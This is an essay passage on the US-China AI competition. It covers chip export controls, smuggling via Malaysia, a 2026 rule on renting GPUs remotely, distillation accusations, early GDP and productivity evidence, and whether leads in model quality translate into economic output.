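OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, but nobody has published a measurement that establishes how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones. Copying a stronger model's most visible abilities would produce this gap, but so would training for the public tests.

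The United States has put more effort into controlling chips. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls seem to have reduced China's computing power considerably. According to Epoch's customs estimates, China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

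Some chips are still smuggled into China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although trade records often disagree for other reasons.

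Chinese companies also found a legal way around the controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Advanced chips now need an American licence if they go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

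So far, the controls have held back China's computing power much more than its models. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries' totals doubled every nine months, China would need a little over two years to reach the present American level, yet its models trail by well under a year. The comparison is imperfect because, according to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the developers of leading models. Still, Chinese developers have evidently made up for much of their chip shortage by copying, doing their own research, or renting chips abroad.

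Britain's bans on exporting machinery also slowed followers without stopping them. But advanced chips are far harder to reproduce than spinning machines. Samuel Slater could rebuild Arkwright's machines from memory, whereas only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Export controls on chips could therefore hold followers back more as AI needs more computing power.

### Growth and productivity so far

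If AI had started a new growth mode already large enough to affect the whole economy, the United States would be a likely place to see it first. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis initially estimated that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025. An economy growing at that rate doubles every 16 or 17 years, close to Hanson's 15 years for the industrial mode. Growth that quarter was strong by recent American standards, but explosive growth would be seven times as fast.

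A new growth mode might take years to show in productivity figures. The Council points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology businesses had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Part of the growth in GDP comes from building AI rather than using it. The Council calculates that AI investment added 1.3 percent to GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, before any gain in productivity. A new data centre counts as output in the year a company builds it, even if it never earns back its cost.

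High test scores do not yet mean that AI models can do an employee's job. Hong tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Official statistics may miss some of the benefits of AI, such as free help with a medical question, but they would be unlikely to miss a tenfold acceleration.

None of this rules out a new growth mode in a sector still too small to affect the total. If a sector that makes up 2 percent of the economy doubled every year, it would be as large as today's whole economy in less than six years. But spending on AI grows more slowly than computing power, because chips keep improving.

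### From a lead in models to a lead in output

A country with the best models does not automatically gain a larger share of world output. China's models trail America's, but its economy is larger at purchasing power parity. A factory owner who runs a hundred production lines with last spring's model may gain more than a competitor who runs only one line with the newest model. The months in the table above measure a difference in test scores, and nobody knows how to convert them into GDP.

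The average Chinese lag of seven months is about a fortieth of the time a world economy growing at 3 percent a year takes to double. If output doubled every year, the same lag would be 0.6 of a doubling, slightly more than Britain's lead over France in cotton spinning. If output doubled every month, it would be seven doublings, more than Britain's lead over Japan.

The delay might also change if leaders stop selling their models, because followers learn a great deal from them. Davidson expects selling to remain profitable after AGI, but a company can still decide not to sell. Anthropic already restricts who may use Mythos 5, the sibling of Fable 5, and Epoch warns that developers sometimes withhold their best models, which its index cannot include. A company could therefore build a long lead in private while public rankings showed a close race.

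Researchers also cannot tell from the present figures whether copying speeds up as much as discovery, the main point in dispute between Davidson and Kokotajlo. The leading score on Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady pace since September 2024. To test the question, they would need to see how the lag changes when progress becomes several times faster.
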